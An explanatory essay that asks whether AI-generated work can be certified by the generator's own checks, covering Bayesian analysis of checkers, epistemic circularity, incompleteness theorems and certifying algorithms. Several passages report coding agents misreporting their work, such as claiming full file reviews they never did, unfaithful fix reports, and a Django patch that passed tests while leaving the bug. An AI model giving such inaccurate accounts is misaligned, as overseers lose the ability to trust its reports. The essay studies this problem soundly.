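# Self-certification in AI-assisted pipelines: can a generator's own checks establish correctness?

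## What does it mean for a pipeline to certify its own output?

Self-certification means accepting an AI system's output because it passed checks by that system or a close copy of it. The practice is most visible in software, where coding agents (AI systems that edit files and run commands with little supervision) write programs and then report whether the programs work. It also occurs when a language model grades, reviews or votes on text that a language model produced. Working out what such checks can show about correctness, and what has to come from elsewhere, involves epistemology, computer science and experiment.

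A pipeline certifies its own output when the generator, meaning the AI system that produced the work, also serves as the checker, meaning whatever accepts or rejects the work, be it a model, a program or a person. Suppose a payroll developer asks a coding agent for a function that counts the working days between two dates. The agent writes the function and six tests for it, runs the tests and correctly reports that they all pass. But the function counts every day from Monday to Friday, including the company's public holidays, and the agent wrote the tests to match. If the developer accepts the code because of the report, the pipeline has certified itself. The interpreter that ran the tests did provide evidence, but only that the function and the tests agree, and both came from the same reading of the request. The head of T-Plan, a testing company with an interest in the matter, calls this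 "a closed loop of confidence" in TechRadar's *AI can't mark its own homework*.

### The internal checks in use

In an internal check, the generator, a copy of it or a similar model gives the verdict with no other source of evidence. An outside check depends on something the generator did not produce, such as a measurement, a source document or a test that somebody else wrote.

In self-critique, the model re-reads its own answer, looks for errors and confirms or revises it. Coding agents do this in a loop. In its Claude Code documentation, Anthropic advises users to give the agent a pass-or-fail check, so that it can do the work, run the check, read the result and try again until the check passes. A script can stop the agent from finishing before then, although Claude Code ends the turn anyway after eight consecutive blocks. The loop is an outside check if people wrote the tests beforehand,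 but it is much closer to self-critique if the agent has just written them itself.

Checking for agreement between repeated answers relies on the randomness in how language models choose words. The user asks the model the same question several times, keeps the most frequent answer and treats the size of the majority as a sign of confidence. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a single-author preprint on combining unreliable problem-solvers, treats this procedure as equivalent to a jury vote. It suits tasks with short answers that are easy to compare. One could generate ten versions of the payroll function, run them on the same dates and compare the counts, but all ten might leave out the holidays.

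The remaining practice is review by a second instance of the model or by a different model. Anthropic recommends that the reviewer start a new session and see only the changed lines and the criteria, without the reasoning that led to the change. According to an Anthropic course, this is meant to keep the verdict from being "colored by the assumptions that produced the code". In a variant described in Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026), a separate grader agent scores the work against a rubric and automatically sends failures back for rework. The Claude Code documentation warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound.

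These practices are common, though how common depends on what one counts. According to ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, 36% of UK business leaders in a survey by the research company GWI cross-check AI output with a different AI tool, and 56% had made a major decision on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. On the code-hosting site GitHub, the company's own reviewer, Copilot, now accounts for more than one in five code reviews by the count in GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. That figure includes reviews of code that people wrote. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, looked only at AI on both sides. Of 2.83 million proposed changes by coding agents, 8.8% had a review by an identifiable AI product. In 208,145 cases the reviewing product was the one that had written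 the code, and in 45,269 it was another product. (The counts are lower bounds, and a person may have looked at the same change.)

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written changes in the more popular repositories. AI systems were the only reviewers for 59% of the rest. For many changes, then, a maintainer may have to rely mainly on the agent's own account.

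### Well-formed, sound and hollow output

Output is well-formed if it has the shape that correct work would have, such as code that parses, a report that cites its sources and reaches a conclusion, or prose that reads fluently. It is sound if it is correct for the task the user meant. It is hollow if it is well-formed but false, unsupported or irrelevant to the task, as the payroll function is. Language models are very good at producing well-formed output, and a reader can confirm that output is well-formed by skimming it for a few seconds.

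Agents' reports about their own work can differ greatly from what they did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files, each small enough for the model to take in at once, and used the logs to determine which files each agent had opened. A file counted as opened if even one distinctive line from it appeared on screen. Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading because the agent either claimed a full review (52.8%) or didn't mention the unopened files (27.5%). Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed deliberately planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened everything. An AI judge classified the reports, but this was still an outside check in the sense used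 here because the judge had the log-based list of unopened files.

A similar pattern appears in real development work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) annotated 435 reports from recorded sessions and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or failed to support. In one session, an agent repairing a database with missing tables added code to create them and reported that this ensured they would exist. When the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared. The new code discarded every database command it received because each one began with a comment. The agent had made a real edit and explained it plausibly, and the fault was exposed only by an outside check, the user's restart.

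Those reports were false or unsupported. The payroll report was true, but the work was still wrong. This is possible because correctness is relative to a specification, which states what counts as correct. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) treats a specification S as a logical condition S(i, o) that is either true or false for each pair of input i and output o. A function f is correct relative to S if S(i, f(i)) is true for every input it may receive. The payroll function is correct if the specification is "count Monday to Friday", but wrong if it is "count the days on which the company is open".

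A passed test therefore leaves two gaps. First, the test covers only some inputs. *SCATE* (2026) describes an agent that reported its tests as "generated and verified" when they exercised only 31% of the branches in the code. Second, the specification behind the test may differ from what the user wanted, and testing more inputs will not close that gap.

*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) traces a repair to the web framework Django line by line and shows the second gap in a test that the agent had not written. Programs often hold text in a buffer until a "flush" command forces it out. In Django, a wrapper's flush command had no effect on the underlying output, and the task was to make it work. The official test wrote some text, called flush, wrote more text, and then checked whether the underlying output had been flushed at any point. An agent running Qwen3-Coder-30B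 made every *write* trigger a flush but left the flush command itself broken. The patch passed the official test and all the additional official checks that Gao had selected, and the agent claimed a fix. When Gao cleared the record of flushes after a write and then called flush alone, the underlying output was not flushed. The patch also introduced a crash on outputs that accept writes but have no flush.

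According to the Anthropic course, a test that existed before the fix and that the agent could not rewrite "is proof the bug is gone". The Django test failed on the original code, passed on the patched code and stayed unchanged throughout. This was good evidence that the bug was gone, but not proof.

### Three senses of "establish"

In the weakest sense, a check can establish that an output is correct by raising the probability that it is. Nine matching answers out of ten can do this, and so can an error-prone reviewer, as long as correct work passes more often than wrong work.

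In a stronger sense, a pipeline certifies one particular output. This requires a sound checker, which never accepts a wrong output or does so only with a small probability known in advance. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes such a procedure for a person questioning a language model about a single claim. The person keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each time the claim passes a check, the person multiplies the score by 1/q, where q is an upper bound on the chance that a false claim would pass that check. The person rejects the claim if it fails any check and accepts it when the score reaches 1/δ. A false claim is then accepted with probability at most δ, however the model adapts its answers. If a false claim would pass each check at most half the time, seven passes are enough for a δ of 1%, because 2 to the seventh power is 128, which exceeds the required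 score of 100. The calculation doesn't use the model's track record, but the guarantee fails if the person sets q too low.

The word can also apply to the generator, as a claim that it is reliable in general. Aksu defines reliability as the share of correct answers among those a solver commits to, over some distribution of tasks, and worst-case reliability as that share on the task where the solver does worst. These can differ widely. For example, a generator may be right 97% of the time on average but always wrong on dates that involve public holidays. High average reliability therefore does not certify any particular output. Certifying one output also shows little about the next, since a model that is wrong nine times in ten can still produce a proof that a proof checker rightly accepts.

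Passing tests usually make it more probable that the code is correct, by an amount that can be calculated. But a developer who reads "all tests pass" is likely to take it as certification.

### What a pass adds

Three quantities are needed. Let p be the generator's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are correct before any check. Let β be the share of correct outputs that the checker passes, and let α be the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that it passes. By Bayes' rule the probability r that a passed output is correct is

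r = pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α)

The numerator is the share of outputs that are correct and pass, and the denominator is the share that pass. In Aksu's equivalent odds form, a pass multiplies the odds of correctness by β/α.

If a generator with 70% accuracy produces 1,000 outputs, and a checker passes 95% of the correct ones, then 665 of the 700 correct outputs pass. The share of passing outputs that are correct depends on how many of the 300 wrong ones also pass.

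| False acceptance rate | Wrong outputs that pass | Chance that a passed output is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 285 | 70% |
| 60% | 180 | 79% |
| 5% | 15 | 98% |
| 0% | 0 | 100% |

With a false acceptance rate of 60%, a pass raises confidence from 70% to 79%. With a rate of 5%, it raises confidence to 98%. In the top row, right and wrong outputs pass equally often, so a pass carries no information. The same is true of a checker that approves everything. If the 60% checker passed every correct output instead of 95% of them, confidence after a pass would rise only from 79% to 80%.

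Measured error rates vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a language-model checker with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on *MATH-500*, a set of 500 mathematics problems. For these rates and the same 70% generator, the formula gives 85%. Other checkers err towards rejecting valid work. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, these programs accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that when a pipeline keeps generating until something passes, rejecting valid work adds attempts but does not reduce the accuracy of the output.

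The formula needs accurate inputs, and α is the hardest to obtain because it is an average over wrong outputs that may differ widely. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* models the false acceptance rate as a property of the individual case, with some errors passing almost every time because the generator tends to make them and the checker tends to miss them. A rate measured on another system's mistakes may therefore be far too low when the checker is a copy of the generator. A pass is also weaker evidence of correctness when p is low, meaning the generator is seldom right.

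One also cannot infer α from the pipeline's own pass rate. In the example with 60% false acceptance, 84.5% of all outputs pass, and 79% of those are correct. A generator that is right 89% of the time would have the same pass rate with a checker that accepts 95% of its correct outputs and none of its wrong ones, but every output that passed would be correct. The two pipelines' records of passes and failures would look alike.

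## Can a source establish its own reliability?

A pipeline's record of passes and failures does not show how reliable its checker is. The same difficulty arises for eyesight, memory, newspapers and measuring instruments, and philosophers have long asked whether such sources can provide the evidence for their own reliability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts that the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him, because he would say yes either way. In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined someone who buys several copies of the same morning paper to assure himself that its contents are true.

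Several respectable theories of knowledge seem to permit reasoning much like that of the man with the newspapers, though hardly anyone would defend him. Philosophers disagree about where this reasoning goes wrong.

### The driver and the petrol gauge

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, who published it in 2000. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets it out step by step. Roxanne drives a car with a petrol gauge that is in fact reliable, but she has never tested it and has no reason to think it either reliable or unreliable. One morning she reasons as follows:

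1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. Therefore the reading matches the contents of the tank.

She repeats this on many days with different readings, notes that the gauge has been right every time, and concludes that it is reliable, without ever checking the tank with a dipstick. Philosophers call this procedure bootstrapping.

Vogel was arguing against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. By that standard, every step is justified. Roxanne's reliable eyesight justifies the first belief, and the reliable gauge justifies the second. The third follows logically from the other two, and the conclusion follows by ordinary induction from a long run of successes. Titelbaum shows that the induction is not the source of the problem. If Roxanne knew at the start that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could reach her conclusion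 after a single reading.

A coding agent would do the same thing if it ran its function, wrote the outputs into the tests as the expected results, and then ran the tests. Any function that gives the same answer twice would pass these tests.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that this "problem of easy knowledge" affects every theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that it is reliable. Requiring them to know first that the source is reliable would avoid the problem, but to learn that, they must know that some of its results are true. That knowledge must come from the same source or from another whose reliability must also be established, and eventually there are no other sources left. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would rather accept that knowledge is too easy than that it is impossible. Roxanne can avoid this choice because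 she could check her fuel gauge against a dipstick.

### Harmless and vicious circles

An argument is logically circular if its conclusion is one of its premises. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) describes an argument as epistemically circular if the conclusion is not a premise but people have to rely on it to obtain the premises. Alston's example is a track record for sense perception. Someone collects a large sample of beliefs formed through the senses, finds that 97% of them were true, and concludes that perception is reliable. However, the investigator has to use the senses to check those beliefs. A second observer or a camera could confirm a belief that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, but somebody would still have to listen to the observer or look at the photograph.

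Alston nevertheless held that such an argument can justify its conclusion. On many theories, a perceptual belief is justified if it arises from experience in the normal way and there is no overriding reason to reject it. The believer need not first have shown that perception is reliable, so the argument's premises can be justified and can in turn justify its conclusion. He also argued that demanding more leads to a regress. If experience justifies a belief only when accompanied by a justified belief that experience is reliable, one could equally demand a justified belief that this combination is reliable, and so on. A reliabilist can likewise reply that Roxanne knows how much petrol she has because her gauge works, whether or not its readings can establish its reliability.

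The reply is plausible for beliefs about the petrol level. Similarly, people who use a nearly faultless generator will mostly end up with correct work even if they never check it. But the reply doesn't help anyone decide which source to trust. In a later book, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston conceded that crystal-ball gazing, if reliable, can also be shown to be reliable by its own record. A driver with a broken gauge who followed Roxanne's procedure would reach the same conclusion with the same confidence. If a check could not have failed, reliabilism makes the value of a pass depend on whether the source is reliable, which is what the check was supposed to establish.

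In a 2004 paper, Michael Bergmann argued that whether circularity is harmless or vicious depends on doubt. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his point, people who doubt a source, or who have considered the matter and suspended judgement, lose their justification for the beliefs that rest on it, and they cannot restore that justification by arguing from those same beliefs. Most people check software because they are unsure of it, and on this account a check that could not have failed is useless to them. The account does not explain why Roxanne's procedure also seems worthless, though, since she has no doubts about the gauge and merely doesn't know whether it is reliable.

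### Checks that could not have failed

Titelbaum's diagnosis does cover Roxanne. He objects to what he calls no-lose investigations, which can support a hypothesis but cannot undermine it. At the outset of such an investigation, the investigator is not yet justified in believing the hypothesis, but knows that the investigation will not justify denying it and will justify believing it if it is true. In his illustration, a king wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man, so he orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he has any, and convincing false ones if he has none. The jester is a ladies' man and every story he tells is true, but the king learns nothing, because he would have heard such stories in either case.

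Vogel had considered a similar objection and doubted it. He pointed out that a person who asks herself whether she is conscious can only get the answer yes, yet she still knows that she is. Titelbaum answers that she was already justified in believing it before she asked, so the first of his three conditions fails. A check that cannot fail therefore cannot settle an open question, though it may be harmless when the question is already settled.

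To exclude no-lose investigations, reliabilists could deny that people are always justified in believing what follows from their justified beliefs. Roxanne may then be justified in her beliefs about the reading and the tank but not in believing that they match. Many philosophers find that hard to accept. Otherwise, Titelbaum argues without claiming a proof, reliabilists must give up the idea that reliability alone is enough. He also suggests that a check is independent partly because the investigator can notice when it goes badly. With a dipstick, Roxanne would have seen a mismatch if there had been one.

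One can also make the point with probabilities. Before a check, the probability that an output is correct must equal the average of its probabilities after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(correct) = P(pass) × P(correct | pass) + P(fail) × P(correct | fail)

If an output is certain to pass a check, P(correct | pass) equals P(correct). A pass can raise confidence only if a failure would have lowered it. For example, the checker described earlier raised confidence from 70% to 98% when an output passed and lowered it to 11% when an output failed.

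A check is evidence against an error only if that error could have made the check fail. The agent's six tests of the payroll function could have caught an arithmetic mistake, so passing them was evidence against such mistakes. But the agent based both the tests and the function on the same misreading of the request, so passing the tests was no evidence that it had understood the request.

Repeating a check does not remove this limitation. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, describes a man who has no idea whether his colour vision works and tests it by having someone hold up coloured cards. When a card looks red, he concludes that it is red and counts this as a success. He could have known before the first card that he would count every one as a success, so his perfect score confirms nothing. Cohen grants that the colours might have seemed unstable,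 and that their stability is some evidence that the man's vision works. But if red things always looked green to him, the colours would have seemed just as stable and his score would have been the same. Repetition can expose random errors, but not an error that the source makes every time.

Jonathan Weisberg located the fault in the structure of the reasoning. His "No Feedback" rule, as Cohen summarises it, applies when someone infers an intermediate conclusion from a premise and then uses it to reach a final one. If the premise alone does not support the final conclusion, adding the intermediate conclusion does not help. A gauge reading of "full" is no evidence that the gauge is reliable, so Roxanne cannot establish its reliability by first inferring that the tank is full.

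Weisberg also argues that the problem persists for a source already known to be reliable. Starla knows that the *Times* is reliable, reads its first sentence, takes it to be true and becomes slightly more confident that the second sentence is true. Weisberg thinks she is not entitled even to this slight increase. Cohen replies that she already had good reason to believe the first sentence, whatever it turned out to be, and has learned only which sentence it is. He also objects that the No Feedback rule forbids too much. It would let people believe that a card looks red and is red, but not that its apparent colour matches its real colour. In *Proper bootstrapping* (2013), Douven and Kelp also say Weisberg goes too far. They argue that modest restrictions on this type of reasoning are enough to answer the objection to reliabilism. Cohen and Weisberg still agree that Roxanne has gained no reason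 to trust her gauge.

### Agreement between witnesses

Asking a source to vouch for itself is a particularly poor way to use it. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* calls it dogmatic to believe that a witness is reliable solely because he says so, but argues that critically examining a rich body of his testimony can be harmless. A long story could contradict itself, so its consistency is some evidence in its favor. Coherentism, the theory that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, takes this idea much further. But it does not solve Roxanne's problem, because her beliefs about the readings, the tank and the gauge fit together perfectly, and she could reach them by exactly the same steps.

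The American philosopher C. I. Lewis made a better case for coherence in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). He imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same detailed story. Each report alone may do little to confirm the story, but together they can make it highly probable, because so many false stories are possible that witnesses who were lying or mistaken would be unlikely to tell the same one.

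Suppose one of ten employees has stolen a laptop, and all ten are equally likely to have done it. Each witness names the thief correctly 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If one witness names Adams, the probability that Adams did it is 40%. If a second witness independently names him too, it rises to 80%. Two witnesses both name the thief in 16% of cases (0.4 × 0.4) and agree on a wrong person in only 4%, so four out of five agreements are correct. A third independent witness who names Adams raises the probability to 96%, even though each witness alone is right only 40% of the time.

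This result depends on two conditions. One is individual credibility, which means that a witness is more likely to name Adams if he is guilty than if he is innocent. If the witnesses had picked names at random, only a tenth of their agreements would be right, and Adams would be no more suspect than before. The other is conditional independence. Let H be the claim that Adams did it, and let E₁ and E₂ be the two reports that name him. Then

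P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

and the same must hold if H is false. The reports may well go together, since both respond to the same theft. But to someone who already knew whether Adams did it, one report would be no help in predicting the other. When both conditions hold, each report multiplies the odds against Adams's innocence by a fixed factor. In the example this is 6, because a witness names him 40% of the time if he is guilty and one time in fifteen if he is not.

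Peter Klein and Ted Warfield, in *What Price Coherence?* (1994), objected that a more coherent set of beliefs can be less likely to be true. Suppose that a detective has strong evidence, including eyewitness testimony, that a man committed a murder, but another credible witness reports seeing him far away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that the man has an identical twin, which would explain the conflicting testimony. The detective's beliefs are now more coherent, but they include an additional one that could be false, so the whole set is less likely to be true. A common reply is that the beliefs should be judged by how probable they are given the evidence, and the detective has new evidence. The objection still applies when someone makes a story more coherent by adding a claim without new evidence. An agent that adds a plausible explanation to its report of a bug fix makes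 the report more coherent, but also adds a claim that may be wrong.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), proved that a more coherent story is not always more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are credible and independent and other things are equal. This holds for any measure of coherence based only on the probabilities of the claims.

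A good fit between an agent's code, tests and explanation has no fixed value as evidence, because its value depends partly on how reliable the agent is, which is what the reader wants to find out. For example, take two stories of three claims each, with a different witness for each claim. Each story has a 10% chance of being wholly true. Story A has a 90% chance of containing exactly two false claims. Story B has a 20% chance of containing exactly one false claim and a 70% chance of containing three. Suppose all three witnesses affirm their claims. If witnesses affirm false claims a tenth as often as true ones, story A is 92% likely to be wholly true and story B 83%. If they affirm false claims half as often as true ones, the figures are 31% for A and 35% for B. Which story is more likely to be wholly true therefore depends on how reliable the witnesses are.

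### When one witness copies the other

In the case of the stolen laptop, suppose that the second witness sometimes copies the first and otherwise answers independently, as before.

| How often the second witness copies | How often the two agree | Chance that the agreed name is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 80% |
| 10% of the time | 28% | 66% |
| 50% of the time | 60% | 47% |
| Always | 100% | 40% |

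A witness who always copies adds nothing to the first report. One who copies one time in ten adds about a third less than an independent witness would. As copying increases, agreement becomes more common but less informative. Two independent witnesses who were each right 77% of the time would agree in about 60% of cases, as would a pair in which one witness copies half the time, so the rate of agreement alone cannot distinguish the two pairs. When the independent witnesses agreed, however, the name they gave would be right 99% of the time.

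Wittgenstein's newspaper reader is in the bottom row of the table. A second copy might reveal a smudge or a missing page in the first, but it will repeat any mistake the reporter made.

Witnesses can also lose their independence without talking to each other. If both watched the theft through the same dirty window, both may have mistaken Baker for Adams. Even someone who knew Baker was the thief could use one witness's report to predict the other's, because it would be a clue to how things looked through the window. Similarly, two sessions of the same model haven't seen each other's answers, but the same training shaped both, and only measurement can show how often they make the same errors.

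Such a measurement requires cases where the truth is known from another source, so that one can see whether the witnesses make the same mistakes. *Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation* contrasts bootstrapping with checking one thermometer against another that is known to be reliable. If the second thermometer were not known to be reliable, agreement between them would prove little, because two thermometers from the same faulty batch might also agree.

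## What can be proved about the output of an untrusted generator?

In mathematics and computing, people can sometimes prove that an output is correct without having reason to trust the program that produced it, whereas agreement between witnesses or thermometers can at best make a claim more probable. According to a popular argument, however, an AI system can never prove its own output correct. In *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself*, the technology entrepreneur Nova Spivack writes that "no self-certifying AI is structurally possible". He groups this result with Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Turing's proof that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program will halt.

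The theorem Spivack describes is much narrower than that sentence. It concerns a procedure that a system runs on itself to check a property of its own behavior, and that must give the right verdict on every input. Spivack accepts that the theorem doesn't limit external verification. He also concludes that a system's report that it is aligned (that it pursues the goals its developers intended) is no evidence of alignment. That may be sensible advice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, because a check that sometimes errs can still provide evidence.

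### What Gödel, Löb and Rice ruled out

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is about formal theories. A formal theory T consists of axioms and rules of inference that are precise enough for a program to check any proof. If T contains enough arithmetic, some of its sentences about numbers encode statements about T's own proofs. One of them, Con(T), encodes the statement that no proof in T ends in 0 = 1. Gödel proved:

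If T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T).

A proof of Con(T) within T would have been poor evidence of T's consistency anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that encodes its own consistency. The theorem also doesn't undermine individual proofs. A proof that 17 × 23 = 391 is as reliable as the axioms of arithmetic it starts from, and a short program can check it.

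Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 is closer to the case of a generator that relies on its own copy. Let Prov(φ) be the sentence that encodes "T proves φ". For every sentence φ:

If T proves Prov(φ) → φ, then T proves φ.

The formula Prov(φ) → φ states that φ is true if T proves it. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this formula only when it also proves φ. Gödel's result is the special case in which φ is 0 = 1, because Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(T).

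A generator that reasons in T cannot justify within T a policy of accepting in advance whatever its copy will prove in T. But once the copy has produced a proof of a particular φ, the generator or anyone else can check the proof line by line and conclude φ.

Henry Gordon Rice's theorem of 1953 concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes and not on how it is written, such as doubling every number it receives. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has it. To prove this for doubling, take any program M and write a new program that runs M, ignores the result, and then doubles its own input. The new program doubles its input if M halts and never answers if M runs forever. An algorithm that could tell whether any given program doubles its input could therefore also tell whether any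 given program halts, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that decides correctness for every program, but some programs are still easy to check. The one-line program "return x + x", for example, clearly doubles its input. In harder cases, a cautious checker can answer "don't know". The theorem limits every algorithm, whoever runs it, so it gives no reason to prefer outside checks to the generator's own. That preference depends instead on whether an error could make the check fail.

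No algorithm can verify in general that a program is correct on all possible inputs, but for many problems one can check a program's answers input by input, according to a problem set for *CSE 531*, a University of Washington course on complexity theory. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* mentions a more mundane obstacle to self-checking, unrelated to Gödel's work.

 As that 2016 paper points out, a verifier that checks itself may contain an error that makes it wrongly confirm its own correctness.

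### Checking a program by questioning it

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a theory of checking answers one at a time. Let f be the function that a program P is supposed to compute. A checker for f receives an input x and the answer P(x). It may toss coins, and it may also run P on other inputs of its choice. It must meet two conditions:

- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts P(x) with probability at least 2/3.
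- If P(x) is wrong, the checker accepts it with probability at most 1/3, whatever program P is.

If P(x) is right but P makes mistakes on other inputs, the checker may give either verdict. Running the checker many times and taking the majority verdict makes both error probabilities as small as the user likes.

Questioning an untrusted program can expose its errors, as one of Blum and Kannan's examples shows. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one produces the other. Suppose the program P reports that graphs G and H are not isomorphic. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of them, shuffles its labels at random, and asks P whether the shuffled graph is isomorphic to G. If the report was right, a correct program will answer "yes" when the coin chose G and "no" when it chose H. If the report was wrong,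 and G and H are isomorphic, the shuffled graph doesn't reveal which one the checker started from. P's answer will then match the coin only half the time, and the chance of matching 20 tosses in a row is less than one in a million.

If P instead reports that the graphs are isomorphic, the checker queries P further to construct the relabelling and then compares the graphs edge by edge.

P supplies all the answers here, just as Roxanne's gauge supplied all the readings. Unlike in Roxanne's case, the verdict also depends on coin tosses that P has not seen, so a wrong report is very likely to fail.

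*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes a related method for correcting errors. Suppose a program adds most pairs of numbers correctly but fails on a few. To add x and y, one can choose a random number r, use the program to compute x + r and y − r, and then use it to add the two results. The r cancels out, leaving x + y, and the program may never have to add a pair on which it fails. If the program fails on x and y, asking it for x + y again would give the same wrong answer. This method depends on errors being confined to a few inputs and on someone knowing a rule that relates the answers for different inputs.

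### Freivalds' test

A checker can test a matrix product without querying the generator. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying two large ones takes many operations. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a product with much less arithmetic. Given matrices A and B and a claimed product C, the checker chooses a random vector r, which is a list of zeros and ones, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is correct, the two are always equal.

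Written row by row, let A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[2, 0], [1, 2]]. Their product is [[4, 4], [10, 8]]. Suppose that a generator returns C = [[4, 4], [10, 9]], with an error in the last entry. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | No |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | Yes |
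| (1, 1) | (2, 3) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | Yes |

Half of the choices expose the error here, and at least half do for matrices of any size and any wrong C. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. With the other entries of r fixed, changing the j-th entry from 0 to 1 changes the i-th entry of Dr, so Dr can be all zeros for at most one of the two values. When Dr is not all zeros, A(Br) and Cr differ.

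A single round therefore misses an error at most half the time, and 20 independent rounds all miss it with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. Each round of the test takes about three million, so 20 rounds take about 60 million.

The bound holds no matter how unreliable the generator is. In the notation used earlier, the false acceptance rate α is below one in a million, and β is 1 because every correct product passes. If only 1% of a generator's products are correct, a product that passes is more than 99.9% likely to be correct. If only one in a million is correct, that probability could fall to 51%, but ten more rounds would bring it back to 99.9%.

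The generator must not have access to r before it commits to C. If the checker always used (1, 0), the second column of C could contain anything and still pass. The same problem would arise if a coding agent wrote both the multiplication routine and a test file with fixed vectors, even though the test would have the form of Freivalds' test.

### Output that comes with a certificate

An output is often easier to check if the generator supplies evidence with it. A certificate is evidence that lets a simple checker confirm the output without trusting the generator. For every input x, a certifying algorithm returns an output y and a certificate w. A separate checker reads x, y and w, and accepts y only if w proves that y is correct for x.

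For example, suppose a program reports 18 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, the largest whole number that divides both. Its certificate is the pair of numbers 4 and −5. The checker confirms that 18 divides 252 and 198, and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Because of that equation, any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 18, so no common divisor can be larger. No certificate exists for a wrong answer. The number 9 divides both, but every sum of multiples of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18, so none equals 9. The number 36 is such a sum, but it doesn't divide 198.

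McConnell and colleagues trace much of the interest in certificates to a bug. In 1991 the software library LEDA gained a program that decides whether a graph is planar, meaning it can be drawn without any lines crossing. The program implemented a well-known algorithm that had been proved correct. In 1993 a researcher sent LEDA's developers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, a graph that the program had declared non-planar, together with a drawing of it in which no lines crossed. The developers took some days to find the programming mistake.

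The program had always supplied a layout when it answered "planar", but no evidence when it answered "non-planar". Mehlhorn and Näher changed it to point to one of two forbidden patterns inside the graph. The pattern is either five points that all have connections to each other, or three points that each have a connection to the same three others. Users only need the proof that a graph containing one of these patterns cannot be planar, not the much longer and harder proof that every non-planar graph contains one. The program has about 900 lines of code, and its checkers have 130.

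McConnell and colleagues insist that it should be easy to understand why a certificate proves the output correct. This requirement excludes using a complete record of the program's computation as a certificate. A checker could confirm that the record is accurate, but that would prove the output correct only if the program were correct. A coding agent's log or step-by-step explanation has the same weakness, because it may accurately describe how the agent reached a wrong answer.

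The checker also needs access to the original input. A sorting program could return a sorted list with half the items missing, and a checker that looked only at the order would accept it. Comparing the output with the input won't help if the program can alter the checker's copy of the input.

A small change in the problem can make a sound checker unsound. Suppose that a program lists the shortest travel time from a depot to every town. If every road takes some time to travel, three conditions prove the list correct:

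1. The depot's own time is zero.
2. No road gives a quicker way to reach a town than its listed time.
3. For every other town, some road into it accounts exactly for its time: the listed time at the start of the road plus the time along it equals the town's own.

Now suppose the road from the depot to town U takes an hour, while a road between U and town V takes no time in either direction. Both towns are an hour from the depot, but a list that wrongly gives zero for both satisfies all three conditions, because the road from V accounts for U's time and the road from U accounts for V's. McConnell and colleagues repair the checker by requiring a numbering of the towns in which any zero-time road used to account for a town's time leads from a lower number to a higher one, which rules out this circularity.

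Because checkers are short, people can often prove them correct. Rizkallah reports in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* that she and her colleagues did this for checkers from LEDA using a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs. *Certifying Software Verification* (Beyer, 2025) presents the same arrangement of program, witness and checker for tools that verify software.

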